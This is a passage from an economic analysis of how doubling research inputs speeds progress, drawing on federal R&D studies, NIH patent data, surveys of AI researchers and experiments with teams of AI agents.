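The same pay rises cause economists who measure research by spending to underestimate λ. Suppose λ is really 0.75 and spending doubles. If a given percentage rise in spending overstates the rise in real inputs by 30 to 50%, inputs grow by a factor of only 1.59 to 1.70. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.41 to 1.49, and an economist who assumes inputs doubled will estimate λ at 0.50 to 0.58. Bloom and colleagues divided spending by a general graduate wage, but this does not remove the error if scientists' pay rises faster than other graduates' pay.

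Higher pay can also draw researchers away from firms that receive no federal money. Goolsbee calls this a direct crowding out of private invention, and it means that a study of only the funded projects will overstate the gain to research as a whole. Neither problem arises when all inputs double, because the number of researchers rises as much as the demand for them. Both problems should also shrink over time as better pay attracts more people into science.

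### Federal research and national productivity

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) followed the effects of funding for longer and across the whole American economy. They identified 257 large changes (increases of at least 5% or cuts of at least 2.5%) in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each change happened. They set aside 46 changes that policymakers had made in response to events such as recessions, inflation and energy shocks. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

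Government R&D capital is accumulated past research spending minus depreciation. When an increase in nondefence budgets raised this capital by 1%, business productivity (TFP) did not change significantly for the first several years, but was about 0.2% higher after 8 to 15 years. The numbers of patents, researchers, science doctorates and technical publications also rose.

Part of the 0.2% came from infrastructure, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and power systems after these budget increases. Excluding this effect, a 1% rise in government R&D capital raises productivity by about 0.11%. Nondefence research makes up about half of that capital, so a 1% rise in nondefence R&D capital raises productivity by about 0.06%. Doubling nondefence R&D capital would therefore make the economy about 4% more productive.

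A rough calculation extends this to a doubling of all research. Nondefence government research averaged about 30% of American R&D capital after the war. If all American research is equally productive and foreign research does not raise American productivity, then r is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2. If foreign research contributes just as much and the United States does about 40% of the world's research, r is about 0.5. Doubling all research would then eventually raise productivity by between 15% and 41%. The semi-endogenous model's figure of 24%, which comes from quite different evidence, falls within this range.

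Several things could bias the result:

- Governments may spend more on research when it looks especially promising. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that Sputnik proved certain feats in space were possible, as well as alarming Congress. This would make the estimate too high. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to allow for it by including the share prices of innovative industries.
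- Companies spend slightly more on their own research after nondefence budgets rise. A full doubling already includes twice as much private research, so counting this response again would overstate the gain.
- Other countries benefit too. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the United States captures only about half of the productivity gains from its nondefence research. But most of the foreign gain is in countries outside the OECD, and some of it probably reflects catching up, which does not move the frontier.

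Defence research had no clear effect on productivity within fifteen years, perhaps because much of it is secret. Clancy contrasts this with work by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen on OECD countries, which found that a permanent 1% increase in an industry's defence research eventually raised the industry's productivity by 0.08%. Clancy suggests their figures may include the effect of some civilian research.

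Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimate that nondefence research earned a return of 140 to 210%. An earlier version of their paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, gave 150 to 300%. Either range suggests that American civilian research as a whole was well below the kind of ceiling Trammell describes.

### Effects on individual firms

National data provide only one economy to study. Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, instead compares American firms, using 6,499 observations between 1950 and 2020. He measures how much each firm's patents overlap in technology with those of each federal agency. When NASA's budget rises, for example, a firm that works on similar technology should benefit more than one that does not.

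Funding leads to government-backed patents about five years later, and Dyèvre then measures how much firms' productivity grows over the next five years. This timing helps him separate the effects of research from those of government orders, which raise productivity sooner but only briefly. For the same reason, he leaves out sectors that sell a lot to the government, such as aircraft and pharmaceuticals.

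Dyèvre found that a firm exposed to 1% more public research was about 0.025% more productive five years later. When he used only 47 budget changes with clearly external causes, the figure was 0.071%. Firms with greater exposure had not been growing significantly faster beforehand, which supports the view that the research raised productivity. But the size of the effect depends heavily on how he measures productivity. In a January 2024 version of the paper, his headline figure was 0.17%.

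These figures are hard to convert into a speed-up. Clancy compares a gain of 0.024% with annual growth of 1.8% and finds that 1% more research makes growth 1.3% faster. That would be more than proportional, though Clancy warns against taking the calculation too seriously. However, the gain builds up over five years, and an economy growing 1.8% a year grows about 9% in that time. If the extra research also lasts five years, growth is only about 0.27% faster. Budget changes usually last longer than a year, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

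The link between funding and patents gives a more direct estimate of λ. Dyèvre finds that 1% more funding for an agency is associated with 0.45% more patents nine years later, when the association is strongest. Comparing firms' exposure to funding and to patents gives 0.55%. At these rates, doubling the money would multiply patents by between 1.37 and 1.46. With Goolsbee's correction for higher pay, the exponent on real inputs is between about 0.6 and 0.8, so doubling real inputs would speed up research by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.8.

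That range is a rough guide. The estimate of the peak is imprecise, and Goolsbee's correction could be too large because more people may have entered the field after nine years. An agency whose budget grows can also hire researchers away from other agencies, which makes its response larger than that of research as a whole. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress.

### NIH funding and private patents

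*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) studied whether companies turn NIH-funded science into inventions. Rigid rules in the NIH's review of applications sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to their promise. The paper compared such areas and found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents.

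At that rate, the $13 billion added to the NIH's annual budget by 2003 would eventually produce about 3,000 more private patents for each year of funding. The early assessments of the doubling were made too soon to count most of them. Dyèvre reports that when NIH funding led to a patent, it did so within ten years of the award in two thirds of cases and within fifteen years in nearly all.

Much of the benefit also appears outside the field that gets the money. Dyèvre takes estimates from the published version of the study of 1.4 extra patents in the targeted medical area and 2.2 in other areas, which an evaluation of one field would miss. If inputs doubled in all fields, each would also receive more ideas from the others, so the effect of funding on a single field understates the eventual gain from a full doubling.

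Azoulay and colleagues' result alone does not give a value for λ, which would require comparing the patents produced by the last $10 million with the average per $10 million. If the last $10 million produced three quarters as many patents as the average, the exponent on funding would be 0.75.

### A larger market for drugs

A full doubling also doubles the number of customers. In 2004, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied how market size affects the number of new drugs, using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs for middle-aged people grew, and the market for drugs for younger people shrank. Birth rates decades earlier had caused these changes, so new discoveries cannot explain them. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market for a category of drugs led to 4 to 6% more new drugs in that category, including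 generics.

Taken literally, this means that a market 20% larger would attract two to three times as many new drugs, and one twice as large would attract at least 16 times as many. The response is so strong partly because drug companies can move researchers and money from one category to another. If the market for heart drugs grows while the market for acne drugs shrinks, some of the extra heart research comes at the expense of acne research. When every market doubles at once, companies don't have this reason to move researchers or money. The response is also a poor measure of technological progress because it includes generics, which are copies of existing drugs.

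As with GPUs, doubling all research inputs already includes the extra research that a larger market encourages, so the larger market is not a separate gain. With λ = 0.75, doubling the inputs speeds up research by a factor of 1.68. Multiplying by another 1.68 for the larger market would give 2.83, which is the speed-up from quadrupling the inputs.

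## Surveys of researchers and experiments with teams and AI agents

Another way to estimate the effect of doubling all the inputs to a whole field is to ask researchers what they would expect, although their answers are opinions rather than measurements. Experiments with groups of people or AI agents measure the effect of group size, but only on problems small enough for an organiser to set and score.

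### Half the inputs for a decade

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. AI Impacts asked random subsets of them to imagine that there had been less of one input over the past decade. For example, one question had them imagine half as many researchers, of the same quality, and then asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

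An answer converts into an exponent if the pace of progress depends on the input raised to a constant power. If halving an input loses a fraction x of progress, then

exponent = −log₂(1 − x)

and doubling the input would multiply the pace by 1/(1 − x).

| What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress | Implied exponent | Implied speed-up from doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the researcher effort | 25% | 0.42 | 1.33 |
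| Half the funding | 35% | 0.62 | 1.54 |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Hardware costs that fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% | 1.32 | 2.50 |

The table treats the hardware question as a halving of compute per dollar, which is an approximation. In the question's scenario, computing would have cost the same as it really did at the start of the period and four times as much at the end. If costs fell steadily, that is about twice as much on average.

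The five exponents add up to 4.4, which would mean that doubling every input makes progress 20 times as fast. That figure is absurdly high, partly because the questions overlap. Funding pays for researchers, chips and datasets, so including it counts them twice, and better algorithms are more a product of research than an input to it. But the exponents for just researchers, datasets and hardware still add up to 2.7, which would make progress nearly 7 times as fast.

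Adding up exponents estimated by halving one input at a time can overstate the combined exponent, even when every answer is right. If two equally important inputs substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, halving either one cuts research capacity by a third. That implies an exponent of 0.58 for each and 1.17 for the two together. But halving both cuts capacity in half, so the true combined exponent is 1. Doubling them one at a time understates it, because each doubling raises capacity by a third and the exponents add up to only 0.83. The overstatement from halving is too small to explain a total of 2.7. Some respondents probably also imagined knock-on effects, such as fewer people entering the field because computing was expensive.

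The funding question comes closest to changing all inputs at once, and its exponent of 0.62 is similar to the values economists estimate from patents. Because smaller budgets would also have lowered pay, the exponent on real inputs should be somewhat higher. The λ implied by the answer about researchers again depends on labour's share of research input. It is 0.69 if that share is 0.6 and 1.04 if the share is 0.4. The lower share may be more accurate for a laboratory that spends heavily on compute.

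All these conversions treat progress lost over ten years as an immediate drop in the pace of research. In the semi-endogenous model, a world with half the inputs eventually lags by however long inputs normally take to double. The number of computer vision authors doubled every 13 months, so halving the effort for a decade should have set that field back about 13 months, or 11% of a decade's steady progress. But the median respondent expected a 25% loss, or two and a half years, from halving the number of researchers alone.

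Respondents may have given more weight to recent years. If half the decade's progress came in its last three years, a 13-month delay would eliminate 18% of that progress. The remaining gap could mean that research gets harder more slowly than in the model. It could also mean that respondents pictured a slower pace without considering that a less advanced field has easier discoveries left. If they did consider this, the exponents in the table are too low.

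### How reliable the answers are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions in a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Respondents again expected the smaller fall in computing costs to reduce AI progress the most. They expected halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress to reduce it the least, although in 2022 algorithmic progress had ranked equal with training data.

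Opinions about every input varied widely, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%. Someone who thought that no progress would have been lost would have answered 100% if they read the question as asking how much would have remained. Wording strongly affected answers elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues did not ask the reverse question, about twice the inputs, which would have been a useful check.

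In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that industry researchers were 61% as common among people who responded as among people who did not. This matters for the question about hardware because companies run the largest experiments, and their researchers know best how a shortage of chips affects a project.

Compute matters much less in estimates from data. The exponent of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk use implies that halving compute would cause a loss of only 13%, compared with the 60% that survey respondents expected. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Douglas and Verstyuk's model fits measures of AI research output over five decades, while the survey asked about the capabilities of AI systems, which also improve when developers use the same algorithms in a larger training run.

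An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked about more compute instead of less. In it, 51.2% of participants expected unlimited compute to at least double the speed of AI research. Almost half expected less than a doubling, so they must have believed that something other than compute would soon hold research back.

### Thirty copies of every colleague

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a far larger change, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Thirty AI copies would replace each employee. Each copy would have the same skills as the employee and think 30 times as fast, so together they would do 900 times as much mental work. The copies would run on additional chips, and the compute available for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

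The interviewees estimated how much faster they would have finished a past project, and how quickly the field would make several years of normal progress. The table shows their answers as speed-ups.

| Researcher | One past project | 3–5 years' worth of progress | 10 years' worth | 30–60 years' worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 3 | 8–11, perhaps far more | – | – | 20 |
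| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5–10 | – |

Forethought summarises the range as a 2- to 20-fold speedup. A 900-fold increase in mental work is nearly ten doublings, so if the speedup were spread evenly, each doubling would make progress 1.07 to 1.36 times as fast. The first doubling would probably speed up progress more than the last, because experiments would become a tighter constraint as the copies multiplied.

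The scenario also combines more researchers with faster ones, and λ applies only to the number of researchers. Suppose a project's time is split evenly between thinking and waiting for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast makes the project 1.94 times as fast. Extra copies could not raise that above 2 unless they also reduced the waiting. The lower estimates could therefore come entirely from faster thinking.

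The researchers disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or fade. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast. A fading speed-up fits the scenario well, because compute grows with calendar time. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it increases about a millionfold in ten years but only 16-fold in two. Researcher 5 expected ten years' worth of progress within one or two years, and so must have thought that better algorithms could replace nearly all the missing compute.

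Most of the five named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main bottleneck. One described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Another pointed to robotics, where collecting data from the physical world would be extremely slow compared with the copies' thinking. One also doubted that so many workers could divide the work at all, because engineers create work for each other by writing code that others must review.

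The researchers disagreed widely about how far careful thought could make up for scarce compute. Their estimates of how much bug-free experiments would speed up experimental work ranged from 5% to a factor of five. Small experiments can replace some large ones, but one researcher warned that certain techniques work only at scale. Training with human feedback, for example, may not improve GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-3.

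These estimates are better evidence about doubling labour alone, because a full doubling would also double the compute for experiments. Forethought also notes that the five interviewees came from the interviewers' own professional networks and probably represent people who expect fast progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories.

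### More competitors in programming contests

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani analysed 9,661 software contests in which groups of different sizes attempted problems with clear scores. They found that with more competitors, each person had a smaller chance of winning and so made less effort, but the group was more likely to include someone with an exceptionally good solution. The loss of effort mattered more when competitors had a good idea of what would work. For highly uncertain problems, adding competitors improved the best result.

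Doubling the number of competitors is more likely to raise the winning score when results are more uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 entries is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. Doubling the number from 10 to 20 therefore raises the winning score by 0.33 standard deviations if effort stays the same. If a standard deviation is 10 points, the gain is about 3 points, and a 5-point drop in everyone's score from weaker effort would more than cancel it. If a standard deviation is 30 points, the gain is about 10 points, and the winning score rises despite the same drop.

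The same numbers give a rough estimate of λ for research in which everyone attempts the same step and only the best attempt counts. If each round of work starts from the last round's winner, and the average attempt is no better than that winner, progress per round is proportional to 1.54 with 10 people and 1.87 with 20. Doubling the team from 10 to 20 therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 1.21, and doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 by a factor of only 1.06. Real research should speed up more than this, because people can choose different problems and combine their partial successes.

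The loss of effort would also be smaller in a full doubling. A contest's prize stays the same when more people enter, but a doubled economy has twice as many customers to reward successful research. There could be twice as many contests of the same size.

### Trammell's experiment with AI agents

AI agents make it possible to vary the number of researchers while keeping their ability the same. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. In his example, the agents would try to improve the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training a language model. The results could show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools increase that size.

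The difficulty exponent could distort the result, because a larger group gets further in the same time and so reaches harder improvements. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and 20 agents double training efficiency in a day. Forty agents would then triple it, which is 1.58 doublings instead of one. Someone who compared progress at the end of the day would estimate λ at 0.66, even though it is 1.

Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same milestone removes this error. If efficiency starts at 1, the idea production function gives

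time to reach A = (A^β − 1) / (αβ × S^λ)

Doubling S divides this time by 2^λ for any β. In the example, 40 agents reach the first doubling in half a day, which gives the correct λ of 1. The organisers would therefore need to record when each group passed each milestone as well as its final result.

They would also have to decide whether to give new agents their own chips for experiments. If they do, the test comes close to doubling every input to the project. If all the agents share a fixed number of chips, the test measures only the effect of extra labour, as in Forethought's scenario.

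### What existing agent teams have shown

Groups of agents have already worked on large projects, though not in an experiment with this design. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

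At first, dividing the work was easy, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each agent could fix a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, and 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files and the new one for a random selection, which let agents find different bugs in different files. His fix is a clear example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, because it let more agents work usefully on one project. Estimating λ would require runs with different numbers of agents, and this was a single run with 16.

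*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) compares a team of AI agents with a single agent at searching for information and writing up an answer. A lead agent that delegated to several others scored 90% higher on Anthropic's internal test than a single agent. Anthropic reports that such teams typically process almost four times as much text as single agents, so much of the gain may come from processing more text. In an early version, one agent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Treating the score as a rate of progress would give an exponent of about 0.5 on the amount of text processed, but a test score is a poor measure of progress, and this test involved answering questions rather than making discoveries.

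Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, all on the same total budget, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task whose steps depended on each other, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower. Because the budget was fixed, these figures measure how much dividing a given amount of work helps or hurts, not the return on doubling it. But they suggest that a λ measured on one problem may be badly wrong for another.

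Volunteers working on NanoGPT have already cut the time to train a small model to a set standard from 45 minutes to under three, on the same eight chips. With runs that short, agents could do hundreds of experiments one after another in a day, so waiting for one result before starting the next experiment would hardly slow them down. In a field where each experiment takes three months, the same agents would have to do far more of their work in parallel, and λ could be lower than for NanoGPT.

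Copies of one AI model also tend to share biases. Trammell says such copies are currently much less diverse than a human team of the same size, which makes them more likely to try the same ideas. An experiment with identical agents could therefore underestimate the effect of a full doubling, in which the new researchers are different people.
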